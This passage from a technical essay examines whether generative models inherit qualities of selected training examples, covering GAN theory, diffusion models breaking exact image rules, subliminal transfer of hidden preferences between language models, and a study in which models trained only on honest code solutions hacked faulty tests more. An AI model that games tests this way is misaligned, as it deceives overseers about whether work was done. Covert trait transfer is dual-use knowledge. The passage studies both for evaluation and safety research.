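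Arora and colleagues proved that a discriminator with p parameters cannot distinguish, to within an error ε, the true distribution from one that contains only about p/ε² different outputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Showing the discriminator more examples does not help, because the limit comes from its size. SmartGD's discriminator has about 1.15 million parameters, so for an error of 0.1 the limit is about 115 million drawings. The theorem limits how much variety the discriminator can enforce, but a generator that only reproduced 115 million stored examples would still match their average number of crossings almost exactly.

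The same mathematics partly supports the inheritance argument. With at least about p/ε² training examples, a small neural net distance between the generated and real examples implies a small distance between their full distributions. Any quality that a discriminator with p parameters can compute then has a similar average in both distributions. Arora and colleagues add that if the human visual cortex works like a network of moderate size, this closeness could be enough to make generated images look realistic to people, even when the generator has not learned the true distribution. SmartGD had only 10,000 examples, far too few for the guarantee to apply.

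A larger discriminator can detect more qualities but needs more examples to generalize beyond the training set. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) analyzes this tradeoff and finds that the generalization guarantee depends on the set of discriminators, not on the size of the generator.

Making the discriminator larger, within practical limits, would not remove every blind spot. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, used pseudorandom generators from cryptography, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no feasible computation can distinguish from true randomness. If a simple type of pseudorandom generator exists, as cryptographers widely believe, then there are simple generator networks whose outputs are far from the examples in Wasserstein distance, yet no discriminator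 of practical size can distinguish the two. Some smooth score must then have clearly different averages on the outputs and the examples, but no practical discriminator can compute it.

Chen and colleagues built these generators by hand and do not claim that ordinary training would produce one. Crossings are also a poor candidate for such a hidden quality, because Tiezzi and colleagues' small network learned to recognise them from labelled pairs of edges. A discriminator is less certain to learn the same test from whole drawings without being told what to look for.

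### A rectangle that is mostly empty

Sometimes no setting of a generator's parameters matches the examples, and then even the best fit can be terrible. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* with a generator that can only choose a rectangle and pick points uniformly inside it. The examples are all valid, but the valid region isn't a rectangle. A rectangle that leaves out one example gives that example zero probability, so maximum likelihood chooses the smallest rectangle containing all of them, however much invalid space it encloses.

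Suppose the valid region is an L inside a square of side 10, with each arm one unit wide. The L has an area of 19 and the square an area of 100. These are the results for two possible rectangles:

| Rectangle | Share of valid region covered | Valid outputs | KL(P‖Q) | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square, 10 by 10 | 100% | 19% | 1.66 | 0.43 |
| One arm, 10 by 1 | 53% | 100% | Infinite | 0.20 |

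With many examples, likelihood training selects the whole square, and 81% of the square's points are invalid even though every example was valid. More data doesn't help, because the error comes from the shapes the generator can produce.

Hanneke and colleagues state that adversarial training has the same limits as any method that never learns which outputs are invalid. It should do better in this example, since a perfect discriminator scores the single arm higher. But the discriminator only learns which areas lack examples, not whether outputs there are invalid or just rare, so it would discourage unusual but good outputs as well as invalid ones.

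The same problem arises in language whenever a rule connects distant parts of a text. Hanneke and colleagues mention formulas in which every opening brace needs a closing one. A model that predicts each character from the previous few can fail to close a brace that opened further back. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a simpler case, sequences of three symbols that are valid only if the last symbol repeats the first. The model chooses the last symbol based only on the middle one. If the nine valid sequences are equally common, a model trained by maximum likelihood produces a valid sequence only a third of the time. It could be right every time by repeating one symbol throughout each sequence, and when the experiment rewarded validity strongly, 97% of the model's outputs were of that kind. Maximum likelihood training doesn't lead to this solution because it leaves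 out the other six valid sequences.

Hanneke and colleagues also studied how much it helps if the learner can submit outputs to check whether they are invalid. They proved that if the learner must return a model of the original type, such as a box in many dimensions, the number of checks needed can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. If it may return a more flexible model, a manageable number is enough. Their method fits a model, tests samples from it, forbids the invalid ones and fits again. If this repeats too many times, it picks one of the fitted models at random and keeps only outputs that a later model could also have produced. Like SmartGD's self-challenging, though, this method uses the criterion during training.

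### Guarantees when the model can match its examples

Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, studied the opposite situation, in which the true distribution is one of a finite list of models the learner can choose. They assume that all the examples are valid. The learner picks the model with the highest likelihood, without checking whether anything is valid.

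A candidate that produces invalid outputs more than a fraction ε of the time has less than 1 − ε of its probability left for valid ones. Rittler and Chaudhuri show that the chance of its fitting n examples at least as well as the true distribution does is at most e^(−nε). For ε = 1% and 1,000 examples, that is about one in 22,000. Allowing for K candidates, and for a probability δ of failure, the learner needs

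n ≥ (ln K + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. With a million candidates and a 1% chance of failure, about 1,840 examples ensure that no more than 1% of outputs are invalid. An argument that relied only on total variation distance would ask for about 368,000. The saving comes from the fact that the examples never fall in the invalid region, so any model that puts probability there pays for it on every example.

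They also proved that the dependence on ε cannot be improved for a learner that must choose from the list. With n ≤ 1/(8ε) examples (12 or fewer when ε is 1%), any such learner has at least a one-in-four chance of exceeding the limit on some problem.

This is the best theoretical support for imitation so far, but it rests on strong assumptions. SmartGD's generator has 84,200 parameters, which at 32 bits each allow so many settings that the formula would require about 187 million examples. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than such counts suggest, so imitation may still succeed, but the theorem doesn't explain why. The assumption that the list contains the true distribution is harder to defend. A fixed network is unlikely to have a setting that exactly matches the distribution of the best drawings from seven programs, and Rittler and Chaudhuri leave the case of a mismatched model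 trained by likelihood to future work.

### Inputs that have no example

A graph-drawing generator has to draw graphs that were not in its training set. P and Q then describe pairs of a graph and its drawing, and the guarantees concern an average over graphs. So a generator could ruin every drawing of a graph type that makes up 1% of the collection, and with a range of 60 the average would rise by at most 0.6 crossings.

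The example set contains no drawing of a new graph for the generator to match. A generator that memorised one good drawing for each training graph and scattered the nodes of every other graph at random would have a perfect training loss. This is why *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* compares generated outputs with data that training never used. Such a generator is unlikely because a network applies the same parameters to every graph, so whatever it learns from one affects how it draws the others. The quality carries over only if good drawings of different graphs share a regularity that the network can represent, and the network learns that regularity rather than another that fits the examples equally well.

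Language models show how much depends on there being a regularity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, considered models trained on text without any errors. They turned each model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and tested it on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors. They proved that

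error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how miscalibrated the model's probabilities are. When erroneous statements greatly outnumber valid ones, a well-calibrated model must err at least about twice as often as the classifier.

Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn it from correctly spelled text, and under the theorem its error rate can be low. Because birthdays follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of them wrong if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, even if every birthday in that text is correct.

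Edge crossings are more like spelling, because the test for whether two edges cross is the same in every drawing. But the theorem only sets a minimum error rate, and crossings are easier to recognise than to avoid. The argument also assumes that new graphs come from the same source as the training graphs. If every new graph is larger than any in the training set, the total variation distance between old and new inputs is 1, so the bound allows the average score to change by the score's full range.

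## Exact rules that are lost and hidden traits that pass through

Image generators lose some yes-or-no qualities even when trained on thousands of examples that all have them, though in theory such qualities should be the easiest to pass on. Language models, by contrast, can pick up a trait of the model that wrote their training examples even when no reader could find that trait in the text.

### Shadows of the wrong length

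Many image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise to each example image, sometimes so much that no picture remains, and the network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes it a little at a time. The loss is the average squared error in the predicted noise, so it has no term for any rule the images follow.

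*Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether diffusion models learn rules that connect two parts of a picture. In the first tests, on large public models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (8 billion parameters) and Flux.1 Dev (12 billion) drew palaces whose shadows fell in the wrong direction and a toy lion whose reflection faced the camera, just as the toy did. The researchers picked out the faulty pictures by hand, so these examples show that the errors happen but not how often.

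To measure the errors, they built four sets of simple 32×32-pixel images in which every image obeys an exact rule and therefore also a coarser one. The next paragraphs explain the results in the last two columns of the table.

| Image | Coarse rule | Exact rule | Invalid images | R² for the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, pole and shadow | Sun and shadow are on opposite sides of the pole | Sun, pole top and shadow tip lie on one line | 30% | 0.85 |
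| Two rectangles at different distances | The nearer one is taller | Heights depend on distance by an exact formula | 40% | 0.83 |
| Two touching circles | The radii differ | One radius is √2 times the other | 42% | 0.57 |
| Two squares | The lower one is larger | Its side is 1.5 times as long | 25% | 0.79 |

Han and colleagues trained a diffusion model from scratch on each set, without captions or labels, using 4,000 images for the sun and shadow set and 2,000 for each of the others. Each model then generated 2,000 new images. A program found the objects in each image by colour, rejected the image as invalid if one was missing, and located key points such as the top of the pole. From these points it calculated the lengths that the rules relate.

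For the sun and shadow, the exact rule is l₁h₂ = l₂h₁, where l₁ is the horizontal distance from the sun to the pole, h₁ is the sun's height above the top of the pole, h₂ is the height of the pole and l₂ is the length of the shadow. R² is the share of the variation in one side of this equation that a straight-line fit to the other side explains. R² was close to 1 when the program measured the training images, so measurement error cannot explain the lower values for the generated images.

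Only one valid image in all four tasks broke a coarse rule, by putting the sun and the shadow on the same side of the pole. The model did much worse on the exact rule, and only 10 of the sun-and-shadow images it generated came within 1% of the correct ratio. Those 10 differed clearly from the nearest training images, so the model had not simply memorised them and could produce a correct picture, though not reliably.

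The success on coarse rules leaves out between a quarter and two fifths of the outputs, which failed a first check for whether every object was present. Every training image contained all its objects, so an image with no pole breaks a rule even simpler than the coarse ones. Some of the outputs that failed may have contained every object, but with one in a colour the program could not detect.

### How much error a rule tolerates

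The gap between coarse and exact rules may come from small drawing errors rather than two different kinds of learning. Suppose a generator draws the two squares with independent, normally distributed errors of about 5% in each side. The smaller squares are roughly 5 to 11 pixels wide, so their errors would typically be half a pixel or less. The lower square would be smaller than the upper one less than once in ten million images, but the ratio of the sides would be within 1% of 1.5 only about 11% of the time. The coarse rule for circles is even easier to satisfy, because a generator can only break it by making the two radii equal.

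Low resolution does not seem to explain the half-pixel error, because the results hardly improved when Han and colleagues doubled the width and height of the sun-and-shadow images. Using 20,000 or 40,000 training images did not improve them either. Replacing the original 14-million-parameter network with more modern designs of 33 million and 130 million parameters made no significant difference. Longer training raised R² from 0.19 after 200 passes through the data to 0.85 after 400, but it was still about 0.85 after 4,000.

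The rule the model failed to learn was also simpler than it looks, because it only required making two lengths equal. The recipe for the training images puts the sun at twice the height of the pole, so the shadow is exactly as long as the sun's horizontal distance from the pole.

These extra tests all used the sun-and-shadow images, and even the largest network was small compared with commercial image generators. Ten times the data or parameters was not enough, but the tests leave open whether a thousand times would be.

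### A theorem about separate patches

Han and colleagues attribute the failure to the training objective and support this with a proof about a simplified diffusion model. Their artificial images consist of patches. The first patch is a fixed pattern multiplied by a random number ζ, and the second is another pattern multiplied by 1 − ζ, so if the first has strength 0.3, the second has strength 0.7. A perfect denoiser's estimates of the two strengths would add up to one at every noise level.

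They prove that a two-layer network trained on the usual loss discovers both patterns but does not keep to the sum. If ψ is the network's combined estimate and c is the correct value at a given noise level, then

average of (ψ − c)² ≥ C

for some constant C greater than zero. In the simplest version, with one artificial neuron per patch, they show that the estimate is wrong on average and also varies when it should be constant. For wider networks, they show that the variation remains as long as the patches have many more dimensions than the network has neurons.

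The network in the proof processes each patch separately. If noise makes a first pattern of strength 0.3 look like 0.4, the second patch contains evidence of the mistake, but the network cannot use it. Changing the loss wouldn't help, because the sum of two separate estimates, each affected by its own noise, can stay constant only if both estimates ignore their patches. The network in the experiments does combine information from across the image, so the theorem does not explain its failure or show that the objective caused it.

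Han and colleagues improved the results a little by training a classifier to tell images that obey the exact rule from images that obey only the coarse one, then using its gradient to steer the removal of noise during generation. R² rose by 0.02 to 0.10, with the largest gain on the circles. Discarding finished images that a classifier rejected worked about as well. The classifiers were right on only 60% to 80% of new images, so the exact rule was hard to detect even with labels. Both methods also require someone who already knows the rule and can prepare images that break it, so the rule is no longer unstated.

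### Learning from invalid designs

An ordinary example set contains no examples that break the rule. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (Regenwetter, Giannone and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a major reason why generators produce invalid designs. It compares training a generator only on valid designs to training a classifier on only one of its two classes. The problem is worse in engineering because invalid designs are often very close to valid ones. A bicycle frame with a small gap between two tubes is unrideable, even though it looks much like one without the gap.

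Regenwetter and colleagues first tested this on points in a plane. The valid points formed clusters, each with an invalid region at its centre. A generator trained adversarially on 1,000 valid points put 10.7% of its own points in the invalid regions, and one trained on 16,000 valid points put 11.9% there. When they added 1,000 invalid points to the original 1,000 valid ones, the share fell to 2.0%. In this version, the discriminator had to distinguish valid examples, invalid examples and generated points, and the generator was trained to produce points that the discriminator would classify as valid.

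They then compared an ordinary generator with two methods that use invalid examples on 12 engineering problems. On 11 of these, the ordinary generator produced between 0.3% and 5.4% invalid designs. Each of the two methods reduced the rate by a statistically significant amount on eight of the 12 problems. The older method, which trains the discriminator to treat invalid examples like generated ones, cut invalid pressure vessels from 1.3% to 0.1% and invalid car designs from 4.8% to 1.9%. The newer method, which also rewards variety, did no better than the ordinary generator on bicycle frames.

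In the twelfth problem, designing ship hulls, a generator trained on 30,000 valid hulls produced valid ones only 6% of the time. Adding invalid examples barely helped, as even the better method produced only 8% valid hulls. This may be partly because a hull has to satisfy many constraints at once. If a generator met each of 55 independent constraints 95% of the time, only 6% of its designs would meet them all.

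Selection often produces negative examples as a by-product. For each training graph, SmartGD's selection kept one drawing and discarded six. A generator that also learned from the discarded drawings would have more information about what the selection excluded. But it would no longer be purely imitating, because it would be learning from the selector's judgement as well as from the chosen drawings.

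### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can acquire a preference from examples that have no apparent connection to it. They named the effect subliminal learning. Researchers in this area call the demonstrator the teacher and the generator that learns from it the student. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a language model that anyone can download. For a preference for wolves, it works like this:

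1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it to love wolves. They then ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000.
3. They fine-tune the student, a fresh copy of the same model, on these answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. The student never sees the instruction about wolves.
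4. They ask the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count the answers that mention wolves.

The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After fine-tuning on the numbers, the student did so in up to 50.4%.

The inheritance argument doesn't predict this, because it only covers outputs of the kind the generator learned to imitate, and number sequences can't be scored for a preference for wolves. The teacher has that preference, and the examples contain only traces of it.

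Cloud and colleagues offered an explanation based on a theorem about a student model that starts from the same parameters as its teacher. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher. The central idea can be derived in a few lines of algebra.

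Let θ be the shared parameters, and suppose that learning to like wolves moved the teacher to θ + εd, where d is a direction and ε is a small number. For a given input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the parameters into the resulting change in the outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about εJd. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, it moves in the direction s = JᵀJd, and

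s · d = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction whenever the teacher's outputs on that input have changed. The input can be anything, including a request for numbers. If d was a gradient step towards liking wolves, a small enough step cannot make the student like wolves less, at least to first order.

The theorem gives the sign of the effect but not its size, and real fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but a system prompt doesn't change them. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect with both prompted and fine-tuned teachers, so the theorem covers only part of what they observed.

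A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, and the direction d has no particular meaning for it. The theorem then gives no reason to expect transfer, though it does not rule it out. This is consistent with Cloud and colleagues' failure to find transfer between independently initialised models.

### Teachers and students that are not copies

Tang and colleagues found that transfer does occur between such models. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, some of which differ only in their initial parameters or the order of their training data. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers generated. Control students learned from numbers the unmodified models generated. The table shows how often a student had a stronger preference than every control student.

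| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial parameters, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

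In every row, far more students beat the controls than chance would produce, so a shared starting point is not necessary. It still matters a lot in Pythia, where the median gain fell from 35 points to about one when both the initial parameters and the data order differed. The medians leave out runs that failed to beat the controls, so the average effect between unrelated models was smaller than the table suggests. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. Training did little of this damage in OLMo, a second family of models. The gap was also narrower there, with a median gain of 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models with different initial parameters and training text.

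Students also differ in how readily they pick up a preference. Tang and colleagues saved models at different stages of their original training and tested many teacher-student pairs. Early versions were often poor teachers or poor students, even when the teacher had a strong preference. Some were good in one role and bad in the other. Most of the variation in transfer could be explained by multiplying two numbers, one for how well the teacher transmits a preference and one for how well the student acquires it.

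Researchers disagree about which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher as a random network that turns a preference into an arbitrary shift in the numbers, which only a closely related network can convert back. This would explain why shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect in earlier experiments. Tang and colleagues tested the simpler possibility that number frequencies alone can transmit the preference. They recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced every number in ordinary sequences with a random draw from those frequencies. The new sequences had no meaningful order, but they preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo, so order probably matters more in some models than in others.

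In Pythia, then, much of the preference was present just in how often each number appeared. No reader would recognise a fondness for dogs in those frequencies, but a student that produces the numbers in the wrong proportions gets a higher training loss. It can lower the loss by memorising the proportions or by adopting the preference that produced them, and a student built like its teacher seems to adopt the preference to some extent.

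*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account with an experiment on the teacher's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. The researchers added a single direction to those activations while the teacher wrote its examples, and students trained on the examples named cats about 20 times as often as the original model did. When the researchers removed that direction, the preference no longer passed to the students.

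Tang and colleagues also tried a richer kind of imitation, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Much of it was visible in the teachers' probabilities. Although the text mentioned no animals, words related to the teachers' favourite animal appeared among the ten likeliest next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. When Tang and colleagues left 43 animal-name tokens out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply. Almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million one, but some remained between copies of the same model.

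### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as an artifact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that adds a small trainable correction to each large matrix of parameters instead of changing all the parameters. The rank determines how complex the correction can be. The student's preference for wolves rose from 20.8% at rank 8 to 50.4% at rank 32, then fell to 10.3% at rank 512, close to where it started. When they trained all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

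Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small Pythia model, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. The two groups used very different models and training settings. Whether full training transmits preferences may depend on these differences, just as transfer with LoRA depends on the rank.

The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. The student that mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time was fine-tuned and tested with Qwen's standard system prompt. Without that prompt in the test, the figure was 12.9%. A student fine-tuned with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in fewer than 1% when tested with Qwen's. Nief and colleagues could remove most of the effect by switching off the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen".

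Students may also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. Students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, and students of dragonfly-loving teachers often chose bees. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how each teacher's preference affected a range of possible answers and found that a student's preference for a related trait can grow more than its preference for the teacher's own trait. A test that covers only the original trait would underestimate the influence in such cases. The influence can also continue past the first student. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and where the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly over later generations.

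The teacher does not have to write the examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method where a prompted teacher scores existing texts and the researchers keep those that best fit its preference. Tang and colleagues report that preferences passed between model families this way, even after the researchers filtered the texts. The method resembles choosing drawings by counting crossings, but here a model does the scoring, and the person who builds the example set may not know everything that raises a text's score.

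### Good answers from a bad prompt

Because of a similar effect, a model can learn bad behaviour even from an example set filtered to keep only good behaviour. People who train language models to write code often check the code with automatic tests. If a test is faulty, the model can pass it by treating the test's input as a special case instead of solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a 2025 post by ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout on the forum LessWrong, reported that training on examples without any such hacks can still make a model hack more.

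In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with a prompt that encouraged hacking, and collected ten answers to each. They then trained the model on only the honest solutions, with the encouraging prompt removed. Afterwards, the model nevertheless hacked more often on problems of the same kind.

Hacks missed by the filter seem unlikely to explain the effect, although filters for this behaviour do let some through. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the researchers kept every answer that passed its tests, and about 1.2% of the resulting 15,599 examples were hacks. But the GPT-4o-mini set had only 146 examples, and in the discussion below *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* its lead researcher said she had checked many of them by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. The team had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version,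 where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was necessary.

The trait more likely passed through the reasoning that the model wrote before each solution. The model mentioned a test case in half of these passages, stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. The filter judged the final code, but the training loss also covered the reasoning, so the model learned to think about the tests even from examples with honest solutions. One reader suggested training on the solutions alone, or on reworded reasoning, to see whether the effect would disappear. The lead researcher agreed that both experiments would be valuable.

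Results on other models also suggest that the cause was at least partly in the text. The team trained several OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Afterwards, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training on the same kind of examples with the encouraging prompt left in. A purely subliminal effect should have been much weaker in models other than the teacher.

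The post also claimed that training on the honest examples led to nearly as much hacking as training on hacks alone. Another reader objected that this comparison was unfair because the training on hacks had kept the prompt that encouraged them. A model trained that way may learn to hack only when told to, which would make it look more honest in a test without the prompt. The objection weakens this claim but doesn't explain why hacking increased after training on honest examples.

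### Which qualities are likely to pass

Low crossing counts are well suited to imitation because small errors have little effect on them. Moving a node slightly in an uncrowded drawing usually changes no crossings, and one extra crossing hardly affects the average. The same errors would matter more if the goal were no crossings at all. A generator can therefore inherit a tendency towards few crossings without reliably producing drawings that have none.

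A quality also has to affect the loss, and people can't reliably judge whether it does by looking at the examples. A language model's loss changes with small shifts in how often each number appears, which a reader would never notice. The network may therefore learn from features other than the ones a person used to select the examples.

A generator's similarity to its demonstrator affects which other traits it learns. SmartGD's generator shares no parameters with the seven programs that drew its examples, so anything it learned from them must have been in the drawings. A language model that learns from a copy of itself can also acquire traits that the examples barely show. One way to test whether the similarity matters is to train an unrelated model on the same examples. If that model acquires the trait about as strongly, the trait is probably in the examples. A much weaker effect would suggest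 that the similarity matters, although the unrelated model might be a poor learner.

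## How to measure whether the quality was learned

A generator that draws few crossings may not have learned to do so from its examples. Any network of the same design might draw about as few, whatever its examples, or the rough layout the generator starts from might already be good. To measure the effect of choosing the examples, we need to compare the generator with a second one that differs only in how its examples were chosen.

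### Setting up the comparison

The test works like this:

1. Choose a criterion and keep it out of training. The selection of examples may use it, but the loss may not, and neither may decisions about when to stop training or which version of the network to keep.
2. Run the scoring program on the examples, to check that it measures what it should.
3. Give the generator inputs it has never seen, such as new graphs, and keep every output.
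4. Score each output, having decided in advance how to count outputs that the program cannot score.
5. Score the alternatives on the same inputs, and compare them with the generator one input at a time.

When Han and colleagues checked their scoring program, they enlarged each image from 32 to 128 pixels a side so that the training images would show the exact rule. But their R² figures leave out the images that the program rejected as invalid, so they describe only outputs that had passed an easier test.

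The most important alternative is the control generator, which has the same network, starting layouts, number of examples and training time as the generator under test, but its examples are chosen at random from the same candidates. For SmartGD, that would mean keeping a random one of the seven drawings of each training graph instead of the one with the fewest crossings. Both generators make the errors that any imitator makes, so comparing the two generators largely cancels those errors.

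The test graphs have no examples, so we have to repeat the selection on them: run the seven programs and keep the best drawing of each graph. These drawings show how well the generator would score if it imitated perfectly. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Drawings of the test graphs | Mean crossings |
|---|---|
| Starting layouts | 38 |
| Control generator | 30 |
| Best single program | 25 |
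| Generator trained on selected drawings | 23 |
| Best drawing of each graph from all the programs | 20 |
| Explicit optimiser | 17 |

The share of the gap closed is

share = (control − model) / (control − examples)

which here is (30 − 23) / (30 − 20), or 70%. A share of 0% means that selecting the examples made no difference to the outputs, and 100% means that the generator does as well as its examples. Without the control, we might credit the examples with the whole drop from 38 crossings to 23. Eight of those 15 crossings disappear even when the examples are a random choice.

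The share is unreliable when the selection was weak. If the best drawings averaged 29 crossings instead of 20, a chance difference of half a crossing would move the share by 50 percentage points, so it is best to report the difference in crossings as well.

In their main text, Wang and colleagues compare SmartGD with its starting layouts, with the programs that drew its examples and with explicit optimisers. They do not report results for a control generator trained on randomly chosen drawings, or the average for the best of the seven drawings of each test graph, so we cannot calculate the share from their figures.

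### What an average leaves out

A generator that averages 23 crossings where its examples average 20 might add about three crossings to every graph, or it might match the examples on 95% of graphs and add 60 crossings to each of the rest. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second the generator fails badly on one graph in 20. A plot of the difference in crossings for each graph would distinguish the two cases, and so would the average difference over the worst 5% of graphs.

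Trimming the data can hide such failures. Han and colleagues calculated R² only from values between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles to keep the fit stable. This excludes the outputs most likely to break the rule by a wide margin.

Looking at groups of cases separately is especially important with adversarial training, which lets a generator leave out whole types of example. Li and Malik warn that better outputs may then only mean that the generator covers less. If the generator makes free-standing images, evaluators can check how often each kind appears. A graph-drawing generator is given its graphs, but it can still draw some kinds badly, so its results need to be broken down by graph size and structure.

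The average also needs an interval, and resampling the test graphs is a simple way to get one. With 1,000 graphs, each repetition picks 1,000 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share of the gap closed. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval. Each time a graph is picked, all of its scores must be included, because graphs differ far more from one another than drawings of the same graph do. If the crossing counts of both generators have a standard deviation of 25 across graphs and a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two drawings of one graph has a standard deviation of about 11, compared with 35 for drawings of unrelated graphs. Comparing graph by graph therefore gives the same precision as using ten times as many graphs, and with 1,000 of them it would estimate a difference of seven crossings to within about 0.7.

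This interval accounts only for luck in the choice of test graphs. Two training runs that start from different random parameters can also produce different generators, so both the model and the control need to be trained several times.

A method can do better than another by relative difference but worse by absolute difference. When Wang and colleagues trained SmartGD on seven criteria combined, it drew 1.3% fewer crossings than ForceAtlas2 by symmetric percent change, but its drawings averaged 26.2 crossings and ForceAtlas2's averaged 25.3. As a hypothetical example, if a generator reduces one graph from two crossings to one and increases another from 100 to 110, the symmetric percent changes are −50% and +9%, an average improvement of about 20%, but the mean number of crossings rises from 51 to 55.5. The relative measure suits someone who mostly draws small graphs, but evaluators should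 choose the measure before seeing the results.

### Ruling out other explanations

A generator can't retrieve a stored drawing of a graph it has never seen, so testing on new graphs rules out the simplest kind of memorisation. But a random split may still put nearly identical graphs in the training and test sets. One check is to find the most similar training graph for each test graph and see whether the generator's advantage shrinks as the similarity falls. Wang and colleagues don't describe a check for near-copies in their main text.

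For images, the usual check is to find the training image closest to each generated one. Han and colleagues described each picture of a sun, pole and shadow by 13 numbers, four for lengths and nine for colours, and measured distances between these lists. They repeated the search with the four lengths alone, because a picture that looks new may only be an old arrangement in different colours. Li and Malik warn that this kind of check detects only near-exact copies, so a generator that slightly altered each stored example would pass.

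Wang and colleagues trained a network only on ForceAtlas2's drawings and showed that copying one dominant source cannot explain the whole result. A stricter test would keep the style constant. ForceAtlas2 can draw the same graph differently from different starting positions, so a researcher could run it ten times on every graph, then train one generator on the run with the fewest crossings and another on a run chosen at random. Style could not explain a difference between the generators, because both would be trained only on ForceAtlas2's drawings. The test would be inconclusive if the ten runs were so alike that the selected drawings barely differed from the random ones.

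The generator may also have learned a different quality that tends to accompany few crossings. Low stress is a poor candidate for SmartGD's low-crossing set. ForceAtlas2, which drew most of that set, averages fewer crossings than neato on the test graphs (25.3 against 31.3) but much higher stress (366 against 252). A generator that had only learned to keep stress low would have drawn more crossings. Bundled edges or wide crossing angles are more plausible.

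We can separate two such qualities by building example sets that differ in one but not the other. For each graph, we can find two drawings with nearly equal stress but different numbers of crossings, then train one generator on the drawings with fewer crossings and another on those with more. If the first generator draws fewer crossings than the second, stress is not the reason. We can also run the reverse test by matching the drawings on crossings and varying their stress. Seven programs may not produce a suitable pair for every graph, so we might have to make some drawings by moving nodes by hand or by program. The method also works only for qualities that somebody has thought to match. Wang and colleagues selected by stress and by crossings separately but do not report matched sets.

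SmartGD's PivotMDS starting layouts average 37.9 crossings on the test graphs, more than almost every other program's drawings, so the low counts were not already there at the start. A good overall arrangement might still make crossings easier to remove, which could be tested by starting from random positions. In their text, Wang and colleagues report this test only for the network trained to reduce stress, not for one trained to reduce crossings or one that only imitates. The stress network's results were at most 4.2 points worse, and training took about 220 passes through the data instead of 130.

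Varying the strength of selection tests several of these explanations together. Suppose four generators learn from a random drawing, the best of two, the best of four and the best of seven. In this invented case, each closes 70% of its gap:

| Selection | Mean crossings in the examples | Mean crossings in the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 30.0 |
| Best of two | 26 | 27.2 |
| Best of four | 23 | 25.1 |
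| Best of seven | 20 | 23.0 |

All four generators have the same network and starting layouts, so neither could produce this trend. The mixture of programs could, because stronger selection favours ForceAtlas2, so running the test on one program's drawings would be safer. Wang and colleagues mention keeping several of the best drawings of each graph, which would weaken the selection, but report no results for this.

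### Why a good similarity score can hide a broken rule

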